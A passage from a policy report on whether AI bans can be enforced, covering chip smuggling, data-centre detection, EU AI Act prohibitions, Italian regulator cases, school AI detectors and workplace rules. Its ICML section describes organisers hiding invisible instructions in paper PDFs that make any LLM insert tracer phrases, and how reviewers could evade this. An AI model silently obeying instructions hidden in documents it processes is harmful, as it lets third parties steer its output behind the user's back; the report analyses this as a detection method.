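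The authority could respond by lowering the limit, but it would then have to find smaller sites. Chips are also improving. An Nvidia B200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so seven of them already exceed MIRI's allowance for an unmonitored group. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis gaming chips and training spread over many small sites, either of which would make detection harder if it became practical.

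### What outsiders learned about Horinger

Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI data centres in China, and satellite images have revealed a lot about it. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used these images to measure the cooling equipment of four buildings and estimated that the computers inside could draw 286 MW. Blurred, coloured traces over the cooling fans showed that some were turning, so those buildings were probably in use. Another group of nearly identical buildings had far fewer cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that they were unlikely to contain powerful AI chips.

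Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses Huawei's sales to work out which chips the buildings probably held, and estimates that the three working buildings had 81,000 H100-equivalents in total. It also reports that builders began clearing the land in October 2023 and that the first AI building was running by June 2025. That interval would have given a treaty's inspectors 20 months' warning.

Satellite images are much less useful for counting chips than for finding buildings, so inspectors would have to count the chips on site. Cottier and Bye's 90% range for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. If Huawei moved 20,000 of them elsewhere, the images might not reveal it, and the moved chips could reach MIRI's limit in a day and a half.

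Horinger is also an easy case because nobody was hiding it. Work began with an official ceremony, and the local government announced the completion of one building. Huawei's chips also make detection easier, because they use about twice as much electricity as H100s for the same computing. A site full of them would reach 10 MW with only about 5,000 H100-equivalents. Newer American chips are more efficient, which makes detection harder.

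Finding every site in China would be a much bigger job. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, have mapped more than 1,000 data centres there for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells such information. They report that published estimates of the country's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15.

### How many chips get past export controls

The closest thing to a real test of chip tracking is the US attempt to keep advanced AI chips out of China, which began in October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s, about a third of China's AI compute. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

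Epoch AI started with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that court cases and press investigations allege were diverted or missing. It then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that about a quarter of the smuggling comes to light, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The resulting estimate of 530,000 depends heavily on this guess. A separate calculation, based on the number of sellers in China and how much each one sells, gave 700,000.

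Other evidence suggests large-scale smuggling. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, found 132 advertisements for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considers the data unreliable. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records to identify likely smuggling routes, including direct purchases by universities.

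Two cases account for about 90% of the diverted chips that Epoch AI could list. American prosecutors accuse people connected with the server maker Super Micro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment through a front company. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites. Nobody has proved that the rest went to China. If 50,000 chips (37%) had left, ten requests to return randomly chosen chips would have had a 99% chance of including at least one that was missing.

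An ordinary visit might not have caught the Super Micro scheme. According to the indictment, the defendants showed inspectors non-working replica servers, and one of them impersonated an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to confirm the identity of everyone they meet and check that the equipment runs. Inspectors can also verify a working chip's identity using a secret key built into it, which is harder to fake than a sticker.

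### Why the smuggling continued

Smuggling chips into China pays well. Epoch AI estimates that they resell there for about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so $100 million of chips could bring in an extra $50 million to $100 million before costs. If smugglers had a 25% chance of paying a penalty, the penalty would have to be at least $200 million to $400 million to cancel that gain, or two to four times the value of the chips.

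BIS has imposed a penalty of about that size, a $252 million fine announced in February against Applied Materials for illegally shipping $126 million of chip-making equipment to China. That was more than half of the nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures that BIS announced over 12 months for smuggling semiconductor technology to China, according to Fortune (2026). Individuals also risk prison. Federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company whom they accuse of helping to smuggle over $300 million of servers, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

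BIS is short of money and works with outdated technology. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the agency in the 2027 financial year, but Avellar and Grunewald say even that wouldn't fully close the gap. They propose that exporters and accredited private auditors do more of the checking. More inspectors would not fix every failure, though. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) reports that former officials allege the Commerce Department, BIS's parent agency, didn't act on evidence of smuggling it already had.

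The rules have also kept changing. In January, BIS began considering licences to sell China chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200, a change that IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates could allow exports of up to a million chips. In May, BIS issued guidance that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences too. They had been buying chips abroad and using them remotely, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). On 16 November, another rule covered some remote access to foreign data centres, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Epoch AI's smuggling estimate doesn't include chips that Chinese customers use over the internet.

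A treaty might not leak as badly as American export rules, which China's government has no duty to enforce. Selling the restricted chips inside China is legal. Under MIRI's treaty, China would have to declare those chips and admit inspectors. Many are probably in ordinary data centres, where inspectors could find them fairly easily if the government cooperated.

But a treaty would also have to be far more accurate than export controls, which can hold China back even if some chips get through. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips make up only about 3% of the world's stock. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, however, one hidden cluster of 1,000 chips is enough for a violation, and the smuggled chips could supply 660 such clusters.

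Epoch AI expects smuggling to be easier to detect than to intercept, because investigators who catch a smuggler can often uncover earlier deals. Discovering past deals is useful for a prosecution, but it would come too late to stop a training run that took a month.

### Chips that report their own location

Remote location checks could shorten the delay. A trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip uses its secret key to prove its identity when it replies. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, the signal took at most 2 milliseconds each way, so the chip should be within about 400 kilometres and can't be in China. A slow reply proves much less, because the chip might be far away or have a poor connection.

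Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Researchers have built a basic version for H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own. A determined owner could still distort the timings or compromise a server, and the method doesn't work until somebody installs the chip and connects it to a network. If a chip stopped replying, BIS would at least have a reason to send an inspector.

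The Chip Security Act, an American bill, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March, and in November legislators were considering including it in the annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, calls the requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed it.

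Under the bill, the Commerce Department could choose periodic audits, which are weaker than automatic checks. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the version the committee approved doesn't require surprise visits. An owner who knew when the auditors were coming could prepare for them.

### What works now and what needs new hardware

Three reports in 2025 examined tools that treaty inspectors might use. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that governments could, in less than a year, start using satellite photographs and thermal images to look for data centres, but cautioned that satellites probably can't tell AI data centres from other kinds. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that data centres already have security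 cameras and that suppliers of specialised equipment may know about a secret site. The third report, by Harack and colleagues, includes many of the same methods, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. All three recommend on-site inspectors, cameras, satellites and protection for whistleblowers.

All three also want chips to provide evidence of how they are being used, but the hardware isn't ready. Scher and Thiergart think current chips probably aren't secure enough even for location tracking, because owners could tamper with them. Avellar and Grunewald are more optimistic about location checks, but they only aim to make smuggling more expensive, so a check can be useful even if some people evade it. A treaty between rivals would need checks that a well-funded government couldn't defeat.

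Inspectors can start work before better chips are available. Baker and colleagues, like Scher and Thiergart, would also have them rerun some declared jobs, as MIRI's treaty would. Secure chips would make monitoring cheaper and less intrusive, which might make it easier for governments to accept. But they would do little to find chips that people already own, because someone with a hidden cluster wouldn't install the new equipment.

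Baker and colleagues are more hopeful than Koopmanschap and Barten about detecting small clusters. They accept that inspections and satellites would struggle to find well-hidden sites, but think whistleblowers and records of each chip's movements could work even if a developer divided a project among several small clusters. A chip leaves the same sales record wherever it ends up. Koopmanschap and Barten reply that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. The two groups disagree partly because they have different chips in mind. Good records could account for nearly all the chips that factories make from now on, but they can't recover the history of a chip that changed hands several times in 2024.

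### How much doubt governments would accept

The International Atomic Energy Agency missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s partly because it relied heavily on inspecting declared sites. It later began to consider everything it could learn about a country's nuclear activities. Avellar and Grunewald draw the same lesson for chips and want inspections to be one part of a wider system.

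Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes an earlier case, the 1963 negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union over a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt each government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

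Governments might reach a similar compromise on AI and ban only what they could detect. Based on the satellite figures, the limit would be near 10²⁶ FLOP. Smaller training runs would remain legal, as underground tests did, and would produce increasingly capable models as training methods improved. The compromise would still be useful to governments that wanted to slow a race, but it would fall short of the near-perfect enforcement that MIRI thinks the danger requires.

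Daley warns above all that better inspections can make an agreement harder to reach. An inspector who can see enough to confirm that a data centre is obeying the rules may also learn its owner's secrets. If the owner restricts what inspectors can see, more doubt remains, and opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand even more access. AI could make this worse because it would help analysts both detect violations and deduce secrets from the same data.

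He therefore considers a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would declare their large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, but could continue building. That would reduce the chance of a nasty surprise. It would appeal most to governments that didn't expect a short lead to become permanent, because a government that did would have little reason to warn its rival.

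### A trial that could settle the question

Governments could test how well the search works before relying on it. They could ask companies and universities to let them secretly use 30 existing clusters as targets, ten each of about 100, 1,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents. A separate team, with only the powers a treaty would provide, would have 29 days to find them. The organisers would count the sites the team found and the buildings it wrongly suspected. Some operators should be free to hide their clusters, since a trial in which nobody tried to hide would overstate the team's ability.

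If the team found all ten of the 1,000-chip sites, the organisers could be 95% confident that it would find at least 74% of similar ones. To show with the same confidence that it would find at least 99%, they would need about 300 sites and no misses. If the team found only a few of the ten, enforcing a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would depend largely on informers and on how well governments could trace the chips.

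A second trial could test the tracing. The organisers would draw a random sample of the AI chips that manufacturers had sold since 2022 and try to locate every one. If they found all of a sample of 3,000, they could be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of the total was missing. But 0.1% of 20 million chips is 20,000, enough for twenty clusters of 1,000. To be equally confident that no more than about 1,000 chips were missing, they would have to locate all of a sample of 60,000. BIS could start on a smaller sample now, because it needs the same information to catch smugglers.

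## Can a ban on using AI be policed?

A ban on using AI works best against a few organisations that operate in public or have to keep records, such as airports, and worst against people using a laptop in private. The methods for finding secret data centres are little help, because a forbidden use of AI may need no more computing than a lawful one. An enforcer has to find out what somebody did with the software, often from a victim, a colleague or a document.

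### What the EU forbids

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act originally covered eight practices:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation in ways that cause significant harm
- scoring people on their behaviour or personality, if this leads to unjustified treatment or to worse treatment in an unrelated part of life
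- predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data, such as faces, to infer a person's race, politics, union membership, religion or sexuality
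- identifying people in public places in real time for law enforcement, with some exceptions

In July 2026 the EU added two more bans, shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. One covers realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person who has not consented, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. The European Commission says both have applied since 2 December.

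Under the new rules, a company that sells an image generator breaks the law if it intended the product to make such pictures. It also breaks the law if customers could foreseeably make them without significant technical changes and the company has no adequate safeguards. A user breaks the law only if they use the system to make such pictures.

The Act leaves out a large group of possible offenders, because its duties for users don't apply to individuals acting in a purely personal capacity. A photographer who made fake nude pictures of a client for work could be in breach, but the authorities would need another law to punish a teenager at home who did the same to a classmate. The EU has mostly chosen to police sellers and organisations, which are easier to find.

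### Eighteen months without enforcement

The EU AI Act's original prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them applied only from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives August 2025 as the date when national authorities could start enforcing them, though many countries still had not named a contact point by March 2026. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

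No official source has confirmed a fine under Article 5. When the Commission consulted member states in 2025, most saw no need to change the list, and they repeatedly pointed out that they had no concrete cases to judge it by. The Commission's announcement that enforcement had begun doesn't name any cases.

Some websites have reported invented fines. *First EU AI Act Fines Issued* (2026), an article from Praesum.ai, describes €18.4 million of fines that the European Commission supposedly imposed on 14 February 2026, nearly six months before its enforcement powers began. The article also claims that the fines concerned paperwork for "high-risk" systems, but the EU has postponed the main rules for those until at least December 2027.

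Four months of real enforcement is too short to judge the law. Companies may be complying, or nobody may have looked closely yet. The Commission's AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" when it checks the makers of general-purpose models, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), so the public might not hear about an early case.

Some of the prohibitions will be much harder to enforce than others. Employees may notice a camera that reads their expressions, and a company that collects millions of faces from the internet takes them from websites whose owners can complain. But a social score may be invisible to the person it harms. A rental applicant whom a landlord turns down might never learn that a score caused the refusal, or that the data came from an unrelated part of their life.

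### What Italy has managed to stop

The best evidence on how a European state might police uses of AI comes from privacy law. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has applied that law to AI more actively than most, and its *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026) describes several cases.

The Garante suspended a system at Milan's Linate airport that let passengers board by showing their faces. Inspectors had found that the airport kept the biometric data of more than 24,500 passengers in a central archive without adequate safeguards. The system was fairly easy to police because it had a known operator in a fixed place and passengers could see it.

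The Garante also issued an order against Clothoff, an app that turns pictures of clothed people into fake nudes. The company behind it is in the British Virgin Islands, where an Italian authority has far less power than it has in Italy.

Another case shows how hard it can be to tell whether a prohibition applies. An Italian start-up developed an add-on for workplace chat programs that used AI to detect stress from what employees wrote. Employees could choose whether to use it. The Garante sent the start-up a warning under privacy law. It is debatable whether Article 5 would also forbid the add-on. Article 5 bans systems that infer emotions at work, but the Act defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that uses biometric data, and the company could argue that a chat message isn't biometric. It could also argue that the add-on had a medical purpose.

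The Garante carried out 130 inspections in 2025 and responded to about 150,000 complaints and reports, most of which had nothing to do with AI. That is more than 1,100 for every inspection, so the authority has to rely heavily on the public to tell it where to look.

### The 2023 block on ChatGPT

Italy has also tried to block ChatGPT nationwide. Its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the block on 31 March 2023 because of privacy concerns and lifted it in late April, after OpenAI had responded to them.

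Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, treated the block as a natural experiment, since it suddenly affected Italian programmers but not those in nearby countries. They studied more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared the four working days before the block with the first four after it:

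effect = (change in Italy) − (change in the other countries)

If something unrelated, such as the approach of Easter, had affected programmers in all four countries equally, the subtraction would remove it.

The block had no significant effect on Italians' overall output, but it made them less likely to close "issues", which are bug reports or requests for changes. On an average day about 1.4% of users closed an issue, and the block reduced that by about 0.45 percentage points.

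Less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days, and project owners accepted a larger share of their changes. This may be because ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that took them a long time to fix. It may also have distracted them.

These results replace an earlier, more dramatic finding by the same researchers. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) looked at about 8,000 users and found that programmers who belonged to an organisation became about 50% less likely to release software in the first two working days. The later paper uses a larger sample and different measures of output.

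Both versions found that Italians quickly looked for ways around the block. A virtual private network (VPN) can make an Italian user appear to be in another country. On the first working day, Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 points more than expected, on an index from 0 to 100. The average rise over the week was about 21 points. Use of Tor bridges, which hide a person's connection and are difficult to block, rose by nearly 10%. Kreitmeir and Raschky used trends in other EU countries to estimate what would have happened without the block.

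This is good evidence that many people tried to evade the block, but it doesn't show how many succeeded. Many employers forbid VPNs on work computers, and Italian programmers could still use other AI tools, such as GitHub Copilot. A block would harm programmers more now than the small effect on output in 2023 suggests, because AI has become far better at programming since then. They would also have a stronger reason to get around it.

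The block had a much clearer effect on OpenAI. Within weeks, the company published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training, and introduced age checks, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). To get these changes, the Garante only had to make access to the Italian market depend on them, and didn't need to monitor users.

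Punishing the company proved harder. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but a court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026. The court ruled on jurisdiction without examining whether OpenAI had broken privacy law, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026).

### The chatbot that stayed online

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek told the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, that it had not entered the Italian market and that EU privacy law didn't apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) records that DeepSeek had by then removed its app from Italian app stores, but that people could still reach the chatbot through its website.

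People in Italy could still use DeepSeek more than ten months later. On 10 December 2025, officials from Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, asked the chatbot how it was, and it replied that it was well. The AGCM (2025) decision concerned whether DeepSeek warned people clearly enough that its answers could be wrong. The company agreed to provide warnings and terms of service in Italian, its first version for a particular country. The AGCM negotiated these changes even though another Italian authority had ordered DeepSeek to stop handling Italians' data.

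DeepSeek was excluded only from Italy's app stores, although the Cross-Border Data Forum describes it as "effectively excluded" from the country. The company had no offices outside China and its chatbot was free, so Italy had few assets to seize and no subscription payments to stop. Italy could have ordered internet providers to block the website, but determined users could have used VPNs, as they did in 2023.

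### When the police are the users

Some American cities have banned their police from using facial recognition, including San Francisco in 2019 and Austin in 2020. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in both cities had since asked other police forces to run searches for them. San Francisco's police had requested at least five searches, none of which produced a match. Austin's had received the results of at least 13. San Francisco's legislators had anticipated this way around the ban and forbidden departments to obtain information that came from the technology.

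New Orleans had allowed its police to use facial recognition in limited circumstances, such as searching for a particular suspect in a violent crime. In 2025 The Washington Post revealed that a private network of cameras had been scanning faces in the street and sending alerts to officers' phones. The police superintendent had paused the alerts shortly before the story appeared.

These rules should have been relatively easy to enforce. A city has only one main police force, and detectives who ask another force for help usually leave a written record. Such records helped journalists uncover the searches, but only after years of breaches. The cities relied on police departments to enforce the rules against their own officers. An outside auditor with access to emails and case files would probably have found the requests much sooner.

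### Schools

In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States announced bans on students' use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026).

A school district can block chatbots on its own laptops, accounts and internet connection, and check whether students have tried to reach them. New York blocked ChatGPT in January 2023 but dropped the policy about four months later. A school's network filter has no effect on a student's phone connection or home computer. Blocking particular websites has also become less effective now that search engines and word processors include AI.

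Teachers can watch students work in class, but homework is much harder to police. A teacher may notice that an essay doesn't sound like its supposed author, but that is weak evidence, since students sometimes improve or get help from their parents. Some schools therefore use software that estimates whether AI wrote a text.

### Why a good detector can still accuse innocent students

Suppose a detector catches 80% of students who use AI and wrongly flags 1% of those who don't. A school runs it on essays by 1,000 students:

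| | If 20% used AI | If 2% used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Students who used AI | 200 | 20 |
| AI users the detector catches | 160 | 16 |
| Students who didn't use AI | 800 | 980 |
| Honest students it wrongly flags | 8 | About 10 |
| Share of flagged students who are innocent | 5% | 38% |

The detector is equally accurate in both cases. The difference is that when few students cheat, a small error rate among the many honest ones produces almost as many accusations as the cheats do. If *u* is the share of students who use AI, *d* the share of users the detector catches and *f* the share of honest students it flags, then

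share of accusations that are false = (1 − *u*) × *f* / [(1 − *u*) × *f* + *u* × *d*]

As more students obey a school's ban, *u* falls, and a larger share of the remaining accusations are false.

The number of honest students falsely accused also grows with each assignment. If an honest student submits ten essays a year, and each has an independent 1% chance of being falsely flagged, the chance of at least one false flag is 9.6%. In the school where 2% use AI, about 94 honest students would be accused during the year.

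Real detectors vary widely in accuracy. OpenAI released one in 2023 that caught only 26% of AI-written text in the company's tests and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. In the school where 20% of students used AI, it would have correctly flagged 52 students and wrongly flagged 72. OpenAI withdrew it within six months.

Detectors can also be much less accurate for some groups of students than for others. *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English-language exam. On average, the detectors wrongly attributed 61% of them to AI. They made very few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. A school that looked only at a detector's average error rate could miss that nearly all the false accusations were against non-native speakers.

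The best detectors are much better than they used to be. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that the strongest commercial product they tested wrongly flagged almost no human-written passages of reasonable length, while an open-source detector wrongly flagged a great many. If a detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of honest students, the share of accusations that were false in the 2% school would fall from 38% to about 6%. But a detector that does well on one set of texts may not do as well on text from a new AI model, a short answer or an essay that a student has carefully rewritten.

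A school can make accusations fairer by using a detector only to decide which students to question. Questioning them takes time, but so does investigating disputed accusations. Suppose a teacher asks each flagged student to explain their essay, and this clears 90% of the innocent students and 20% of the guilty ones. In the 2% school, about one innocent student and 13 guilty ones would still be accused, so the share of accusations that are false would fall from 38% to about 7%.

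### How a conference caught its reviewers

The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) found a way to detect AI use without judging people's writing style. Researchers review each other's papers for the conference, and many reviewers have submitted papers of their own.

ICML had two rules for reviewers. One group couldn't use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, at all. The other could use them to understand papers and polish reviews. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive rule had to follow the strict one.

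*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains how the organisers checked whether reviewers had used LLMs. They made a list of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. In the paper's PDF, they hid an instruction, invisible to human readers, that told any LLM to include both phrases in its review. If a reviewer gave the PDF to a chatbot and copied its answer, the two phrases would usually appear in the review.

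The organisers found that 506 reviewers had broken the strict rule in 795 reviews. They deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, that were connected with 398 of these reviewers. They also removed 51 reviewers who had used AI for more than half of their reviews.

False accusations were extremely unlikely. The chance of picking a particular pair of phrases was less than one in ten billion, and a person checked every flagged review in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and mentioned it. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance that the strict rule would wrongly flag even one review in the whole set at 0.0001. By comparison, a school detector with a 1% error rate would wrongly flag about ten of every thousand honest essays.

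But the method misses many violations. Although most leading models followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time in tests, a reviewer could evade detection by removing the instruction, rewriting the chatbot's answer, or asking for help without uploading the paper. Information about the method was public for almost the whole review period. The 795 cases are therefore a minimum, and probably involve the most careless offenders.

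The penalty should have deterred them. Suppose a chatbot saves a reviewer four hours, and a rejected paper costs the reviewer 300 hours of work. The reviewer would do better to obey the rule if the chance of losing the paper was more than

4 / 300 = 1.3%

A rejected paper still has value because its authors can submit it elsewhere. But even if rejection meant losing only 40 hours, a 10% risk would be enough to deter reviewers. The 506 reviewers probably either didn't know about the hidden instructions or didn't think anyone would act on them. Publicising the penalties may deter more people next year, though they will also learn to check for hidden text.

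ICML had several advantages over a school district. It controlled the files that reviewers received, the reviewers had agreed to follow the rule, and it could reject their papers. A teacher could hide a similar instruction in an assignment, but a student who typed the question into a chatbot would leave the instruction out.

Other conferences have chosen a rule that is easier to follow. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, let authors and reviewers use LLMs in 2026 if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the results. ICLR still has to catch people who lie about using LLMs, but honest users have no reason to hide it. A complete ban would affect many researchers. According to the website AI Productivity, more than half of those in a 2025 survey by the publisher Frontiers said they had used AI in peer review.

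### Forbidden AI at work

Employers have more control than conferences, since they can monitor work computers and dismiss people. Yet many employees break the rules. Gillespie and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Almost half of the employees who used AI admitted using it in ways that broke company policy, and 57% said they had hidden their use. In a smaller American survey the same year by Anagram, which sells security training, 45% of employees said they had used AI tools that their employer had banned.

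These figures are self-reported, and some respondents may not know their employer's rules or may not want to admit breaking them. The figures also count harmless uses, such as asking AI to improve an email, together with serious ones, such as disclosing a customer's medical records. But they suggest that a written ban on its own has little effect.

An employer can block AI websites on its network and use software that warns staff when they try to paste confidential material into one. An employee can avoid both by photographing the screen with a phone. Providing an approved tool may be more effective. If a banned chatbot saves someone five hours a week and the approved one saves four, breaking the rule saves only one more hour. The company can also set up the approved tool to keep confidential data out of public services, which was probably the purpose of the ban.

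### Models on private computers

All these methods work less well when people run open-weight models on their own machines. A chatbot company can see what its users ask, and an employer or internet provider may notice the connection to the chatbot, but none of them can see what someone does offline with a downloaded model.

The hardware doesn't have to be unusual. Each parameter of a model normally takes up two bytes, but users can compress it to half a byte with some loss of quality. A model with 30 billion parameters then needs

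30 billion × 0.5 bytes = 15 gigabytes

which fits in the memory of a good gaming graphics card. Millions of people own one for reasons that have nothing to do with AI, so a list of buyers would be useless to the police.

An authority's best chance to act is before people download a model, since nobody can recall the copies afterwards. It can require the developer to add safeguards, or order a website to stop distributing the model. The EU's prohibitions apply to open-source systems as well as commercial ones. But if users retrained a model to remove its safeguards, a court might have to decide whether that counted as a "significant technical modification" for which the original developer isn't responsible.

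Large companies are more visible than private individuals, but even they may find it hard to give up an open-weight model. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees criticised the growing use of Chinese open-weight models by American companies such as Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs consider the models a security risk and warned that removing them later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

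A company that wanted to remove a banned model would first have to find every copy. Its engineers might have retrained the model and given it a new name, and a supplier might have built it into another product. The company would then have to test a replacement in each place, because a different model could respond differently to the same instructions.

The committee chairs recommended banning use of the models only in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. That ban would be much easier to enforce, because the government knows who its contractors are, can require them to list the models they use, and can cancel a contract if the list is false. It would have no similar way to check or penalize a student who ran the same model at home.

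### Which use bans hold

Bans are easiest to enforce when they apply to a small number of known users who need permission for any exception. The EU's rules on police use of live facial recognition are a good example. A country that wants to allow it must pass a law setting out the conditions. Police can then use it only for certain purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim or preventing a terrorist attack. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance, except in an emergency, when the police must ask for approval within 24 hours. The police must also register the system and notify two regulators of each use.

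An auditor could compare those approvals with the system's own records. If the system had run on 40 days but judges had approved only 35, the police would have to explain the other five, even if nobody had complained. The American cases suggest that the auditor should be independent and also check requests to other forces.

Bans on a company's product are the next easiest to enforce, as long as the company has something to lose. OpenAI changed ChatGPT to get back into Italy. DeepSeek withdrew its app but kept its website running. An anonymous developer with no Italian assets might ignore an order altogether.

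Bans on what individuals do in private are the weakest, but some are weaker than others. A fake nude picture, unlike a chatbot's help with a private letter, has a victim who may report it. In 2025 the Garante Privacy received 854 reports of people sharing, or threatening to share, intimate material without consent, with or without AI. In the most common type of case, however, the victim was being blackmailed by someone they couldn't identify. A ban can help such a victim get a picture taken down even if the police never find the person who made it.

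Schools, unlike the police, can change the task. To find out whether a student can write an essay, a teacher can have the student write one in class, by hand or on a computer without internet access or AI software. Homework would then be for practice, and a student who let a chatbot do it would be less prepared for the essay that counted.

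## How much surveillance would enforcement take, and of whom?

A ban on building superintelligence would at first require close monitoring of chip factories, data centres and perhaps tens of thousands of AI researchers. Most other people would notice very little. That could change if someone could build a forbidden system on a home computer, or if existing AI models could do the forbidden research. Enforcers would then have to watch far more people or accept missing some violations.

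### From chip factories to chatbot users

MIRI's treaty would put the most people under surveillance, because it covers research as well as chips. ControlAI's licensing scheme concentrates on large training runs and data centres. A third scheme, Plan A, is by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it would let several companies continue towards superintelligence under a "verified slowdown" agreed by the United States and China.

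| Who is watched | What the watchers collect | Who collects it | Rough number | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip factories | Output and the destination of each chip | Inspectors | Two or three leading plants, plus China's | Treaty, Plan A |
| Data centres | Chip counts, power use, jobs run | Inspectors or a regulator | 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW; 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW | All three schemes |
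| Cloud customers | Identity, compute used, purpose | The cloud company, for the government | Unknown | British bill, licensing |
| AI researchers | Interviews, job changes, code, perhaps activity on work computers | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | 5,000 to 70,000 | Treaty |
| Chatbot users | Requests and answers, scanned by software | The AI company, with inspectors checking | Anyone using a model on monitored chips | Treaty, if models can do AI research |
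| Pupils and employees | Drafts, websites visited, files sent | The school or employer | Everyone under the rule | Use bans |

The data-centre figures are worldwide and include many sites without AI chips.

The number of researchers depends mostly on how the authority defines the term. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to progress. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. Adding everyone who works for a relevant hardware company would bring the total to around a million, and tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI.

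If a team of inspectors could interview two people a day for 220 days a year, 12 teams could interview all 5,000 company staff every year. Interviewing the conference-goers as well would take about 160 more teams. Interviewing a million people would take nearly 2,300 teams.

### Why research is harder to watch than training

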